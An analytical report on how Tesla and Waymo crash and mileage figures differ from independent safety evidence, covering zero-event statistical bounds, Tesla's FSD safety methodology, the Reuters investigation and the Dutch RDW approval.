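# Investor-facing capability metrics as a substitute for independent safety evidence

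## How company performance figures differ from safety evidence

Companies that build self-driving cars or frontier AI models (the most capable general-purpose systems, such as those behind the leading chatbots) publish many figures about how much people use their products and how well the products work. Most of these are investor-facing metrics, which companies publish mainly to inform or persuade investors and customers. Examples include miles driven, weekly rides and test scores. Safety evidence is data or argument about how often and how badly a system causes harm under stated conditions of use. The public has far less safety evidence, so shareholders, journalists and some regulators use the company figures instead.

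Tesla's *Q2 2026 Update* (2026), the slide deck the carmaker released with its second-quarter results, has a chart of the cumulative miles customers have driven with Full Self-Driving (Supervised), or FSD, on a scale that runs to 12 billion. FSD steers and brakes by itself, but an attentive human driver has to stay ready to take over. Another chart counts paid miles in Robotaxi, Tesla's taxi service. These charts show investors that customers use the software and that use is growing. The text of the deck has no crash figure, and the mileage curve would look the same whether ten billion miles of driving included a hundred serious crashes or a hundred thousand.

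### Four kinds of figure

A usage figure measures how much people use a product. For example, *Waymo's California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up* (Hubbard, 2026) reports that Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company, completed 1,528,823 driverless rides in California in September 2026. A capability metric, such as the share of exam questions an AI model answers correctly, measures how much a system can do, or how well.

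A company's safety claim is about harm, but the company gathers and analyzes the data itself. For example, Loupia (2026), in *Waymo affirme avoir évité 841 blessures en 271 millions de miles parcourus*, reported Waymo's claim that its cars had 841 fewer injury crashes over 271 million driverless miles than human drivers would have had over the same distance.

Evidence is independent when the company does not control its data, method or publication. It can be a crash study or an official finding. *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans* (Sataua, 2026) reported that California regulators had called Waymo's cars an "imminent hazard" and taken them off freeways after repeated incidents in construction zones. That finding is a judgment rather than a rate, so it does not refute Waymo's claim about injuries. A fleet can have a low crash rate overall and still be dangerous in particular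 places, such as construction zones.

People often mix up these kinds of figures, sometimes on purpose. Elon Musk, Tesla's chief executive, said that "safe unsupervised" driving would need data from 10 billion FSD miles, and Electrek's *Tesla reaches 10 billion FSD miles* (2026) reports that the fleet has passed that mark. More data may well help Tesla's engineers improve the software. But the total is a usage figure, which a fleet can reach by driving enough miles, regardless of how many crashes it has.

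### What makes evidence independent

Whether evidence is independent of a company depends on who holds the data, who chose the method, who else can access the records, and who decides whether to release the results.

Tesla's *Article 39*, a web page of studies supporting the company's case for European approval of FSD, reports 74 to 84% fewer activations of automatic emergency braking with FSD than in manually driven Teslas. Tesla recorded the braking events, chose them as a stand-in for crashes, picked its own cars as the comparison, and published the result. The figures may be correct, but readers cannot check them without records that Tesla holds.

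California's ride data are only partly independent of the company. Waymo records its own trips, but the California Public Utilities Commission, which licenses passenger services in the state, collects the figures every quarter and publishes them. Outsiders can then calculate figures that a company would be unlikely to advertise. Hubbard, for example, found that Waymo now drives nearly half of its miles in the state without a passenger.

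A study requested by a company may or may not be independent. In 2017 Uber's self-driving unit asked RAND, a US research organisation, to help devise a framework for measuring the safety of automated vehicles, and RAND wrote the report for a broad public audience. Readers of such a report need to know whether the company could have changed the text or stopped its publication. This control is easy to miss, because a test by outsiders looks independent even when the company can withhold a bad result. A company with that power may publish only the tests that went well, a practice known as selective disclosure.

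### Where the figures appear

Company figures reach the public through several channels, and US law gives different people a claim over each.

Analysts and shareholders follow earnings calls and the accompanying written updates. Investors who traded on a false statement there may sue for securities fraud, as may the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the US markets regulator. Customers read marketing pages, and they can bring false-advertising claims, as can consumer-protection agencies and sometimes competitors. Software developers, business customers and the press read launch posts, in which AI companies announce new models. Much the same parties can sue over launch posts as over marketing pages, along with investors who traded on what they read. Prospective shareholders read a prospectus, which a company issues when it offers shares to the public. Buyers can sue over a material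 misstatement in it without proving that the company meant to deceive them. Agency staff read regulatory filings, as do journalists and researchers if the agency publishes them. The agency is usually the one to act on a false filing, with a fine or a suspended permit.

Companies often publish the same document in more than one place. Tesla (2025) posted its third-quarter update on its website in October 2025 and attached the full text to a filing with the SEC. Executives then discuss the numbers on a call with investors. According to the transcript from Tesla (2026), the July 2026 call opened with the head of investor relations warning that actual events could differ from the forecasts. Such warnings matter in court, where the tests for a misleading statement are strict, but they don't help a reader who wants to know about crashes, because a company can report its mile count truthfully in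 all of these places without mentioning a collision.

### What a crash-rate claim needs

A claim about how often cars crash needs a defined event, a measure of exposure, a matched baseline and a range of uncertainty. Company statements often leave out at least one of these.

*Tesla touts 380,000 unsupervised robotaxi miles with 'zero notable incidents'* (Compton, 2026) reports that Tesla's AI chief said on the July call that the robotaxi fleet had driven more than 380,000 unsupervised miles with "zero notable incidents". Official crash statistics have no category for notable incidents. Without a definition, readers can't tell whether a scraped bumper counts or look up how often human drivers have notable incidents.

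A raw crash count can mislead in either direction without exposure, the amount of use over which the crashes are counted, measured here in miles. Waymo's crashes in Los Angeles tripled as its fleet grew, but crashes per mile fell and most of the crashes were minor (Enrico, 2026, *Waymo triplicó los choques de sus robotaxis en Los Ángeles*). The miles also have to be of one known kind. Tesla announced 1 million "unsupervised" miles in early September 2026 (Dow, 2026, *Tesla announces Robotaxi has driven 1 million unsupervised miles*) and 10 million "autonomous" miles three months later. It had not made clear whether the second figure included supervised driving or testing before paid rides began (Kothari, *Tesla Robotaxis Have Surpassed 10 Million Autonomous Miles*), so a crash rate based on that figure could not be interpreted.

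The baseline is the comparison rate, usually that of human drivers, and it has to cover the same kind of event on the same kind of road. Figures for Google's early test fleet, the forerunner of Waymo, show how much this matters. *Driving to Safety*, a 2016 paper by RAND researchers Kalra and Paddock, reports that the fleet drove about 1.3 million miles in autonomous mode from 2009 to 2015 and had 11 crashes, seven of them too minor to require a report to the state. The paper puts the rate for human drivers at 1.9 reported crashes per million miles, or about 3.8 including an estimate of unreported crashes.

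Google's 11 crashes amount to 8.5 per million miles, about four and a half times the reported human rate. Fortune (2016) cited University of Michigan researchers who found a similar ratio, nearly five, for self-driving vehicles. But the Google ratio compares all of Google's crashes, however minor, with only the human crashes that were reported. It drops to 2.2 when the human rate is an estimate that includes unreported crashes, and to 1.6 when only Google's four reportable crashes are compared with the reported human rate. A Virginia Tech team cited by Kalra and Paddock concluded that the fleet might have fewer property-damage crashes than human drivers, but that it had driven too few miles to support any conclusion about injuries or deaths.

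Four crashes is also a very small sample. The usual 95% interval runs from about one crash to about ten, so the true rate could have been less than half the reported human rate or about four times that rate. The ratios also don't measure the crash rate of a driverless car, because the cars had trained operators on board who, by Fortune's account, had stepped in 13 times to stop the car from causing an accident.

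### The zero-event bound

A clean record over a short distance is weak evidence of safety, so a company whose cars have had no serious crash still needs statistics to show how strong its evidence is.

Suppose that events happen independently of one another at a constant rate of *r* per mile. The chance of seeing none in *N* miles is then e^(−*rN*). Now find the highest rate that would still leave a 5% chance of a clean record. Setting e^(−*rN*) equal to 0.05 and taking logarithms gives

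*r* = −ln(0.05) / *N* ≈ 3 / *N*

This is the 95% upper limit. At any higher rate, at least one event would have occurred more than 95% of the time. The true rate may be far lower, since the limit is the highest rate that a record with no events leaves open at this confidence level.

For Tesla's 380,000 miles, the upper limit is 7.9 incidents per million miles. So even if "notable incident" meant any crash that a human driver would report, the clean record would be compatible with any rate from close to zero to four times the human rate.

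Kalra and Paddock calculated how many miles a fleet would need to drive to show that its fatality rate is no higher than the US average. They used a formula from a reliability-engineering textbook, C = 1 − R^n, where C is the confidence level, R is the chance of getting through one mile without a failure, and n is the number of miles. Solving for n gives ln(1 − C) / ln(R). US roads had 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles in 2013, so R is 1 − 0.0000000109, and at 95% confidence the fleet would need to drive about 275 million miles without a death. If one death occurred, it would need roughly 435 million miles.

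The human fatality rate changes over time. In 1994 it was 1.73 deaths per 100 million miles, which would have put the requirement at 173 million miles. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US road-safety regulator, estimates 1.10 for 2025 in *Trump's Transportation Department Announces Record-Low Traffic Deaths & Fatality Rates in 2025*. For 2026, NHTSA's *Traffic Safety Facts Crash Stats* (2026) gives 0.99 for the first quarter, and the non-profit National Safety Council's *Traffic Fatalities Down Slightly in First Half of 2026* gives 1.12 for the first half. Those two estimates put the requirement at 303 and 267 million miles, respectively. Kalra and Paddock add that the overall rate includes motorcycles, whose riders die about 20 times as often per mile. Leaving them out would lower the human rate and raise the miles needed.

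Measuring the safety of self-driving cars is the easy case, because a large enough fleet will eventually have a fatal crash. To estimate its death rate to within 20%, a fleet would have to record about 96 deaths, which would take 8.8 billion miles at the human death rate. The table gives results for three kinds of event at 95% confidence. The last row assumes that the cars are 20% safer than human drivers and allows an 80% chance of detecting the difference.

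| What the miles should show | Deaths (1.09 per 100 million miles) | Reported injuries (77) | Reported crashes (190) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rate no worse than the human one, with no events at all | 275 million | 3.9 million | 1.6 million |
| Rate known to within 20% | 8.8 billion | 125 million | 51 million |
| Rate below the human one, if truly 20% lower | 11 billion | 161 million | 65 million |

Kalra and Paddock concluded that developers could not "drive their way to safety" before selling the cars. They assumed a fleet of 100 cars running around the clock, which would need 12.5 years to cover the 275 million miles and 400 years to cover the 8.8 billion. A contributor to *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, a December 2025 discussion on a system-safety mailing list, accepted the arithmetic but asked why the fleet was limited to 100 cars. The contributor calculated that 100,000 cars, each driven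 an hour a day for 250 days a year, would cover the 8.8 billion miles in 14 years.

The objection is reasonable, and events have partly supported it. Waymo now adds about 50 million miles a quarter, according to El Español's *Waymo suma 50 millones de millas autónomas cada trimestre* (2026), so it covers 275 million in under a year and a half. Its 271 million miles are already more than enough to detect a 20% improvement in injuries, so the argument over that claim is more about events and baselines than sample size. Detecting the same improvement in deaths would take 11 billion miles, or 55 years at the current pace. If the true death rate were half the human one, however, the RAND formula gives roughly 1.1 billion miles, which would take between five and six years.

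Tesla's robotaxis have much less mileage to support a safety claim. If nobody died in their 10 million miles, the upper limit on their death rate would still be 30 per 100 million miles, about 27 times the national rate. In 2016, Fortune quoted Paddock as saying that even 10 million miles would not support statistical conclusions about safety.

The formula also assumes that the rate stays constant, which requires the same software and the same mix of roads throughout. But companies often update their software and expand into new cities. Strictly, the count of miles restarts after each major change, and a company can include its older miles only if it shows that the new version is at least as safe as the one that drove them.

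## Tesla's crash statistics for Full Self-Driving

Tesla publishes crash figures as well as mileage. Since 2018 it has reported how far its cars travel between crashes with driver-assistance software on, next to a national average for all cars. Its executives have used these figures to claim that a car on Full Self-Driving (FSD) is seven or ten times safer than a human driver. Tesla's data do show fewer serious crashes per mile with FSD on than off, but the difference is about twofold on matched roads. Most of the advertised advantage comes from the comparison Tesla chose.

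### From the Autopilot reports to the safety page

The early reports covered Autopilot, Tesla's older and simpler system, which is meant for highways. According to the car-news site InsideEVs, the first report, for the third quarter of 2018, gave one crash per 3.35 million miles with Autopilot, one per 1.92 million miles in Teslas without it, and a national average of one per 481,000 miles. By the first quarter of 2025, the Autopilot figure had risen to 7.44 million miles and the figure without it had dropped to 1.51 million. Tesla North's *Tesla Q3 2025 Safety Report* (2025) put the national average at about 702,000 miles, based on federal data for 2023. Dividing 7.44 million by 702,000 gives 10.6, roughly the "ten times safer" that executives began to cite.

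InsideEVs complained in 2024 that the reports left out how severe the crashes were, whether the driver or the car was at fault, what the driving conditions were, and any data on FSD. The lack of road types was a serious gap, because cars crash far less often per mile on highways than in towns. If a driver uses Autopilot on the highway and drives by hand everywhere else, Autopilot looks safer even if it prevents no crashes. This may be why Teslas driven without Autopilot seemed to crash more often over the years. In early 2024, Autopilot's best quarter, they averaged 955,000 miles between crashes, half the 2018 figure.

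In November 2025, Tesla launched a safety page shortly after a Waymo co-CEO called for more data. The page covered FSD without Autopilot, separated highways from other roads and, according to *Tesla releases detailed safety report after Waymo co-CEO called for more data*, defined Tesla's crash categories for the first time. Tesla advertised seven times fewer major collisions, seven times fewer minor collisions and five times fewer collisions off the highway.

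Tesla has since updated the numbers. Its February 2026 edition lists 830 major collisions in about 4.4 billion North American miles with FSD, or one every 5.3 million miles, compared with one every 660,000 miles for US drivers overall, according to Drive Tesla Canada's *Tesla Releases New FSD Safety Stats After Crossing 8.2 Billion Miles Driven* (2026). In June the FSD figure was about 5.5 million miles, according to Internet Info Agency (2026). By November 2026 Tesla was claiming nine times fewer major collisions. Motorhead's *Tesla FSD and Robotxis Become Less Safe Than Humans* (2026), a newsletter post critical of the company, cites that claim and adds that recent editions show FSD cars travelling fewer miles between collisions than before. Any such decline would partly reflect where people use the software, since non-highway driving grew from 36% of FSD miles in the November 2025 edition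 to 42% in the October 2026 edition.

### How executives used the figures

Tesla's chief financial officer, Vaibhav Taneja, told investors on the July 2025 earnings call that "a car on FSD being 10x safer" would drive sales, according to a Reuters (2026) investigation of the statistics. Taneja likened the $99 monthly subscription to having a chauffeur for $3.33 a day. Tesla's board chair, Robyn Denholm, repeated the tenfold claim in November 2025, at the meeting where shareholders approved a pay package worth up to $1 trillion for Musk.

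Musk showed the same meeting a chart with the claim "85% less crashes", which came from the revised method. This restates the sevenfold claim, since one-seventh as many crashes is about 86% fewer. He then said, "We almost feel comfortable allowing people to text and drive," and added that Tesla would look closely at the safety statistics and allow it within a month or two. Six months later Tesla had not allowed it and still warned on its website that FSD requires "active driver supervision".

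The crash statistics could not have justified letting drivers text in any case. Tesla collected them from drivers it had told to watch the road and monitored with a cabin camera. If those drivers prevented crashes by taking over in time, the crash rate would rise once they looked at their phones, and the existing figures do not show by how much.

### How Tesla calculates the advantage

The headline ratio depends on which crashes Tesla counts, when it counts FSD as engaged, how it separates road types and which cars it compares. Philip Koopman, an engineering professor at Carnegie Mellon University who specialises in autonomous vehicle safety, reviewed these choices in *New Tesla FSD safety data* in November 2025, a few days after the page appeared.

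For its own cars, Tesla counts a collision as major if it sets off an airbag or another single-use restraint, such as an explosive seat-belt tensioner. A minor collision sets off none of these but changes the car's speed by at least 8 km/h within 150 milliseconds. The cars report both kinds automatically, and Tesla counts them regardless of who was to blame. Koopman approves of counting crashes regardless of blame, because a company could use arguments about fault to discard inconvenient ones.

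For the national average, Tesla divides the total miles driven in the US by the number of vehicles involved in crashes covered by the Crash Investigation Sampling System, a NHTSA sample of police-reported crashes in which at least one passenger vehicle was towed. Tesla rejected two other federal sources, one because about 72% of its crashes had damaged only property and the other because it covered only deaths. It argued that the towing sample was the closest match to its own major collisions.

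But tow trucks often remove cars whose airbags never went off, so the national figure includes many milder crashes than Tesla's. Tesla's formula also counts every vehicle involved in those crashes, so if two cars collide and only one is towed, both go into the national total. A Tesla that drove home from the same crash would go into Tesla's total only if its own restraints had fired.

Some of the mismatches make other drivers look safer. Tesla's sensors can record crashes that nobody reports to the police, which the national figure omits. The national mileage also includes trucks and motorcycles, but the sample counts only crashes in which a passenger vehicle needed towing, so the average driver looks slightly safer than in a strict comparison.

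Tesla attributes a crash to FSD if the software was active at any point in the five seconds before impact. This rule captures many cases in which the driver grabs the wheel or the software disengages at the last moment. NHTSA's Standing General Order, which requires companies to report crashes involving driver-assistance systems, uses 30 seconds. If a driver took control ten seconds before a crash, Tesla would have to report it to NHTSA but would not count it against FSD. Tesla would presumably count it as a manual-driving crash instead, which would lower FSD's crash rate and raise the manual rate it is compared with. Koopman argues that drivers facing an unexpected danger can need much longer than five seconds to respond. A 30-second window would also include some crashes that FSD had nothing to do with, so a fair count probably lies between the totals the two windows would give, and only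 Tesla has the records to determine it.

Tesla's separate national crash rates for highways and other roads rely partly on its own data. The federal sources have no breakdown that matches Tesla's, so Tesla measured how much more often its own manually driven cars crash off the highway and applied the same proportions to the national average. It estimated the national rate of minor collisions in a similar way, from the ratio of minor to major collisions among manually driven Teslas. Press coverage of the November page attributed the figure for all drivers, one minor collision every 178,000 miles, to NHTSA, but according to Tesla's description of its method, the figure is Tesla's estimate and not an NHTSA measurement.

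Tesla's comparison also sets newer cars against older ones. Koopman told Reuters that this was like comparing the speed of a jet airplane with that of a World War II bomber. The average Tesla is 4.1 years old and the average US vehicle is 12.8, according to S&P Global Mobility figures that Reuters cited. Most carmakers have added automatic emergency braking and blind-spot monitoring to their ranges in the years between.

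### The Reuters investigation

Reuters published its investigation on May 28, 2026. Its reporters interviewed nine former Tesla data labelers, who annotated driving video to train the software, and a former Tesla self-driving engineer. Reuters also asked 11 traffic-safety researchers to review the method behind the statistics.

Seven of the labelers said they would not trust FSD to drive them. They and their colleagues described clips of cars failing to pull over for emergency vehicles, not braking on freeway off-ramps and, in one case, hitting a concrete wall. Reuters did not see the footage. The accounts are good evidence that these failures happen, but labelers see only the clips Tesla assigns them, so nobody can estimate from their accounts how often the software fails.

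Marco Benedetti of the University of Michigan, a former NHTSA statistician, recalculated Tesla's tenfold safety advantage using only crashes with airbag deployments on both sides of the comparison. The advantage fell to about threefold, and two other researchers checked the calculation and agreed. Tesla could have made the same comparison, because the federal sample records which crashes set off airbags. Benedetti cautioned that the result did not mean FSD was three times safer than the average driver, because the comparison still had other problems. The tenfold figure also pooled FSD with Autopilot, whose miles are mostly on highways.

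Ten of the 11 researchers said that Tesla's statistics amounted to misleading marketing rather than a serious safety investigation. Reuters did not report the eleventh researcher's view. Ten also said that Tesla was comparing human drivers with other human drivers who had FSD to help them, rather than comparing people with a machine.

Some of the researchers also dismissed Tesla's claim that FSD could save more than 32,000 lives and prevent 1.9 million injuries a year. The calculation assumes that FSD-equipped Teslas replace every vehicle in the country, including freight trucks and motorcycles, and that each Tesla is at least seven times safer than the vehicle it replaces. Tesla did not respond to Reuters' detailed questions.

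### Correcting the comparison

A short calculation shows how much the choice of crashes matters. Let *f* be the rate of major collisions with FSD, *t* the national rate based on towing, and *a* the national rate based on airbags. Tesla's sevenfold claim is that *t* / *f* = 7. If the towing rate is three times the airbag rate, then *t* = 3*a*, and

*a* / *f* = 7 / 3 ≈ 2.3

With this correction, seven times fewer crashes becomes 2.3 times fewer, a reduction of about 57% rather than 85%. The same correction would change the current claim of nine times fewer crashes to three times fewer.

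The factor of three is approximate, since Benedetti worked it out for the older figures, and it may be too large. Tripling the national average in the February 2026 edition gives about 2 million miles per airbag crash. In that edition, manually driven Teslas averaged 2.2 million miles per major collision if they had modern safety features, and only 855,000 if they did not. The latter are mostly early cars. If the correction were exactly right, a manually driven modern Tesla would be barely safer than the average 12-year-old car, and an old Tesla would crash more than twice as often as other cars of its age, which is possible but odd. Tesla's count would also be larger than a federal count of airbag crashes because it includes some collisions in which a seat-belt tensioner fired but the airbags did not, and because Tesla's sensors detect crashes that police reports miss.

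It is better to compare Teslas with other Teslas than with the national average, as Koopman recommended. Tesla's own page lists 8.9 million highway miles between major collisions with FSD and 5 million for manually driven Teslas with active safety features. Koopman divided the first number by the second and got 1.8. Both groups are fairly new cars with similar equipment, and the same sensors record their crashes, so the comparison mostly avoids differences in vehicle age and crash definitions.

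The February 2026 totals for all roads give a larger advantage of 2.4, but people use FSD disproportionately on highways. The study page that Tesla prepared for its European application makes it possible to adjust for this, because it breaks down North American crashes and mileage from January to October 2025 by road type. Arterials are main roads for through traffic, urban collectors carry traffic within a town, and local access roads are mostly residential streets.

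| Road type | Share of FSD miles | Share of manual miles | Major collisions per million miles, FSD | Major collisions per million miles, manual | Manual rate divided by FSD rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highway | 63% | 46% | 0.118 | 0.213 | 1.8 |
| Arterial | 11% | 10% | 0.144 | 0.459 | 3.2 |
| Urban collector | 22% | 33% | 0.383 | 0.760 | 2.0 |
| Local access | 4% | 11% | 0.597 | 0.999 | 1.7 |

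Across all roads together, FSD had 0.200 major collisions per million miles and manually driven Teslas with active safety features had 0.507, a ratio of 2.5. To remove the effect of road type, take FSD's crash rate on each kind of road, multiply it by the share of miles that manual drivers cover there, and add up the results:

(0.457 × 0.118) + (0.100 × 0.144) + (0.330 × 0.383) + (0.113 × 0.597) ≈ 0.262

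If people used FSD on the same mix of roads as they drive manually, it would have about 0.262 major collisions per million miles. The manual collision rate would then be 1.9 times the FSD rate, down from 2.5 times.

### What remains of the advantage

Tesla's strongest evidence is this comparison within its own fleet, which it calls the "most direct and statistically valid" one. The sample is large, as the February edition covers about 35 billion manual miles with active safety features and the 4.4 billion with FSD. FSD does better on all four types of road, and none of the differences is likely to be due to chance. On local access roads, where the advantage is smallest, the 95% interval runs from 21% to 55% fewer major collisions.

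The trend also favours Tesla. On urban collectors, FSD's rate of major collisions fell by 43% between 2024 and 2025, while the manual rate hardly changed. Tesla reports significant improvement on all types of road except highways, but this overstates the evidence for arterials. The 40% drop there is based on only ten crashes in 2024, and its interval includes zero change. On highways the rate rose by 17%, which could easily be due to chance.

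Tesla has also become more open about the limits of its data. On its safety page, it acknowledges that differences in reporting criteria and fleet make-up may push the national average up or down. On its European study page, it states that the fleet comparisons do not control for weather, traffic, time of day or the difficulty of the situation, and rightly tells readers to treat the results "not as causal estimates from a randomized experiment". On its page for customers, however, Tesla calls the improvement in safety "clear and undeniable".

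Those missing controls could explain some, or conceivably all, of the twofold difference. Drivers decide when to switch FSD on, and Reuters noted research showing that people often avoid driver assistance in complicated traffic. Koopman adds that the software reportedly turns itself off in sun glare, when people also drive worse. The drivers may differ too. Koopman divided the 6.4 billion miles Tesla reported by the 2.9 million US vehicles equipped with FSD and got only about 2,200 miles per vehicle over its lifetime. A minority of owners must therefore do much of the FSD driving, and they may be older, richer or more careful than other owners.

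Koopman concluded that the November report had so many flaws that there was "nothing useful" to learn from it about the practical safety of FSD, and that a fair comparison could even show FSD to be more dangerous. One of his weaker objections concerns Tesla's definition of a highway. He suspected that it was distorting the results, because Tesla's baseline has about three times as many major collisions per mile off the highway as on it, whereas federal data show nearly twice as many deaths per mile on rural roads as on urban ones. But rural roads are not the same as highways, and deaths are not the same as airbag deployments, so the two ratios don't have to agree. The breakdown by road type also answers part of his criticism. It is reasonable to infer from it that attentive drivers using FSD have had fewer airbag-level crashes than people driving similar Teslas by hand on similar roads, though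 it is still unknown how much of the difference the software accounts for.

The supervising driver's effect on the collision figures is the hardest to separate out. Former employees told Reuters about clips in which a driver took over at the last second because FSD had not recognised a pedestrian in a crosswalk. When the driver prevents a collision, the figures omit the software's failure and make FSD look safer. Tesla lists the driver's ability to take control among the reasons for its low collision rates. The statistics therefore measure the driver and the software together, and cannot show how safe the software would be alone. The rate at which drivers intervene would be more informative. Tesla tracks this rate internally, and one former employee said it went "up and down like the stock market" with each software update.

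The statistics are also weakest for the most severe crashes. A violent impact can destroy the equipment that sends the data, and Koopman knows of several fatal crashes from which Tesla says it received no data. The safety page doesn't give a death rate. Tesla says this is because the cars' automatic reports don't record whether anyone died, but Koopman replies that the company must report known deaths to NHTSA anyway and could use claims data from its own insurance business. Lambert (2026), in *Tesla's record month*, found four fatal crashes among the 236 that involved Tesla's driver-assistance systems in July 2026, the most in any month so far.

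Koopman pointed to insurance records, which Tesla does not control. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, a research group funded by insurers, has found that Tesla's losses are unremarkable for injury and medical claims, and it regards features like FSD as conveniences rather than safety equipment. The loss figures cover Teslas whether or not FSD was on, so they don't contradict the fleet comparison, but they make it harder to believe that the cars are several times safer than others on the road.

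### The senators' letter and NHTSA's response

On June 16, 2026, Democratic senators Edward Markey and Richard Blumenthal wrote to NHTSA about the Reuters findings. In the letter, published by Senator Markey's office (2026), they objected to the mismatched crash categories, the older comparison cars, the five-second rule and automatic reporting that can miss crashes. They argued that inflated figures could lead drivers to rely on FSD too much and make it harder for the agency to spot defects.

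They also blamed NHTSA, which collects crash reports from carmakers but does not require them to say how many miles their systems drove. Without mileage, the agency cannot calculate the crash rates that would confirm or refute Tesla's claims. According to the letter, Tesla is the only company that regularly withholds details of its crashes from the public as confidential business information. NHTSA can reject requests to keep these details confidential. It also doesn't require independent checks of the safety statistics that companies advertise.

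The lack of mileage data also limits Tesla's critics. Motorhead counted 950 airbag crashes involving Tesla's driver-assistance systems in federal reports for the first nine months of 2026. Highway crashes rose 160% from the year before, and crashes elsewhere rose 186%. FSD mileage was also growing fast, but the federal reports don't show by how much. Motorhead's conclusion that crashes grew faster than miles therefore requires mileage data from another source, most obviously Tesla.

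The senators asked NHTSA to collect mileage, fleet size, road type and operating conditions, along with the data and methods behind any public safety claim a company makes. They also asked the agency to answer five questions by July 6, including whether it had ever evaluated the claims that FSD is seven or ten times safer and whether it had asked Tesla for the underlying data.

NHTSA said it had received the letter and was reviewing it, according to Claims Journal's *Senators Ask for Review of Tesla’s ‘Full Self-Driving’ Safety Data* (2026). A few weeks earlier, NHTSA had referred Reuters' questions about Tesla's safety claims to the Federal Trade Commission, which polices deceptive advertising. The commission declined to comment. By then Tesla had given its statistics to regulators in Sweden and the Netherlands, according to Reuters' *Exclusive-Tesla presented misleading ‘Full Self-Driving’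 safety data to European regulators* (2026).

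## The use of Tesla's figures in European approval

In the US, carmakers certify their own vehicles and the regulator checks them afterwards, but in the European Union they need an authority's approval before they can put a system like FSD on the road. European officials therefore had to decide whether FSD was safe, and Tesla gave some of them the same statistics it uses to sell the software. No public evidence shows that those statistics were decisive in the first approval, in the Netherlands, and some suggests they were not. But the Dutch regulator has kept most of its evidence secret, so outsiders cannot check why it approved FSD.

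### The exemption for new technology

UN Regulation 171 sets the rules for driver-assistance systems in Europe. FSD does not comply with several of them, so Tesla combined the regulation with Article 39 of the EU's vehicle-approval law. EVXL's *Tesla FSD (Supervised) Set for Netherlands Approval on April 10* (2026) describes Article 39 as a way to exempt technologies that existing rules do not cover. The applicant has to show that its technology is at least as safe as one that meets the requirements it cannot.

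Tesla asked for five exemptions. Two, one for highways and one for other roads, would let FSD start manoeuvres such as lane changes by itself without asking drivers to put their hands on the wheel. A third would let it start these manoeuvres even when it had just warned the driver to pay attention. The other two would let it corner harder than the regulation allows and exceed the detected speed limit to keep up with traffic.

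An Article 39 application starts with one national authority, in this case the RDW, the Dutch vehicle authority. The RDW can issue a provisional approval valid only in the Netherlands, which other member states may then accept on their own territory. For approval across the EU, the RDW applies to the European Commission, and the member states vote in a technical committee. Approval requires the support of 55% of the states (15 of the 27), representing at least 65% of the EU's population. Ford used this route before Tesla and, according to the RDW, has an Article 39 approval for BlueCruise, which lets drivers take their hands off the wheel on motorways.

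### The Dutch approval

Tesla approached the RDW in late 2024. In a letter that November it linked to its US safety report and claimed that "increased usage" of FSD "leads to safer roads", according to Reuters.

Tesla also discussed the application in public. After it posted about the RDW on X in November 2025, the RDW confirmed only that Tesla was scheduled to demonstrate in February 2026 that FSD met the required standards. When Tesla named another expected approval date the following spring, the RDW said it does not normally comment on applications because the information is market-sensitive.

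The RDW approved FSD for Dutch roads on April 10, 2026, after examining it for more than a year and a half. Electrek (2026) reported that Tesla's test programme had by then included over 1.6 million km on EU roads, more than 13,000 ride-alongs with customers and over 4,500 track scenarios.

In its announcement, the RDW called FSD "safer than other driver assistance systems", citing its strict monitoring of the driver. It also warned that the US and European versions are not comparable, because cars in Europe run different software. If so, Tesla's American crash statistics would be weak evidence about the European version even if they had no other flaws.

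Six days later the European Transport Safety Council (ETSC), a road-safety group, sent the RDW nine questions. In *Questions on RDW's Approval of Tesla FSD Supervised* (2026), it asked the regulator to publish the evidence behind its safety claims and argued that research had found no convincing safety benefit from assisted driving beyond that of mandatory features such as automatic emergency braking. By June the RDW was describing FSD as "at least as safe as" other driver-assistance systems, which is a weaker claim, though Article 39 requires only equivalent safety.

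### What Tesla presented and what the RDW says it used

On June 15, 2026, Reuters published correspondence obtained through public-records requests. Soon after the Dutch announcement, a Tesla policy manager had emailed Swedish regulators to ask for a similar approval. He attached slides with Tesla's estimate that FSD could have saved 32,000 lives and its sevenfold safety claim, which depends on mismatched crash definitions and an older comparison fleet.

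The Swedish slides cannot have influenced the RDW's decision, which it had already made. The November 2024 letter could have, but Reuters reported only that Tesla had presented the statistics. newmobility.news' *Reuters* (2026) went further, stating in its headline that Tesla used misleading data "to win FSD approval in Europe".

The RDW told Reuters that it "does not rely on marketing claims or external statistics", but did not say whether it had assessed Tesla's US figures. After the Dutch infrastructure minister discussed the approval in parliament on June 16, the regulator gave a fuller account in its *Explanation of the type approval of FSD Supervised*. Its staff had carried out more than 1,000 test runs of their own, and testing on tracks and public roads had taken more than 3,000 hours. The staff had also compared data from FSD test cars driven in Europe with data from recent Teslas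 without FSD, and reviewed Tesla's data collection and statistical analysis.

This account leaves out what the RDW measured, which could have been crashes, emergency braking or something else. The comparison also does not match the conclusion, since the RDW compared Teslas with and without FSD and then declared FSD at least as safe as other driver-assistance systems.

On its evidence dashboard for the application, Tesla says it froze its collision data in October 2025 for an audit "conducted in collaboration with RDW" that took several months. The audited records are much better evidence than the sevenfold claim, but most of them come from North America, whereas the RDW's account mentions only driving in Europe. The two descriptions can both be true, because a regulator can audit data and then give them little weight. The North American crash data were apparently part of the review, but the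 RDW has not explained how much weight it gave them.

Norway's road authority, which has seen data from the Dutch assessment, said the data were "not the same as what Tesla publishes on its website", according to Reuters' *Pressured by Tesla, European regulators keep 'Full Self-Driving' safety data secret*. In emails to drivers, the authority added that Tesla's published statistics make the cars look safer than the regulators' data do. These statements are the best outside evidence for the RDW's claim that it did not simply adopt Tesla's marketing figures.

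### The studies on Tesla's dashboard

The figures are presented more carefully in the dashboard than in the slides. The dashboard has eight studies. The first only shows where people drive, and most of the others report an incidence rate ratio, which is the rate of an event with FSD divided by its rate in a comparison group. A ratio of 0.25 means a 75% lower rate of events with FSD, and a ratio of 1 means no difference. In the table, "manual" means Teslas driven by hand, with active safety features such as automatic emergency braking.

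| What Tesla studied | FSD exposure | Comparison group | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Major collisions, North America | 1.9 billion miles | Manual, North America, 25 billion miles | Ratios of 0.31 to 0.60 by road type |
| The same FSD collisions against European driving | 1.9 billion miles in North America | Manual, Europe, 7.8 billion miles | Ratios of 0.57 to 1.00 |
| Automatic emergency braking, Europe | About 1 million miles by test drivers | Manual, European customers, 8.2 billion miles | 0.03 to 0.30 on three road types, 1.05 on local roads |
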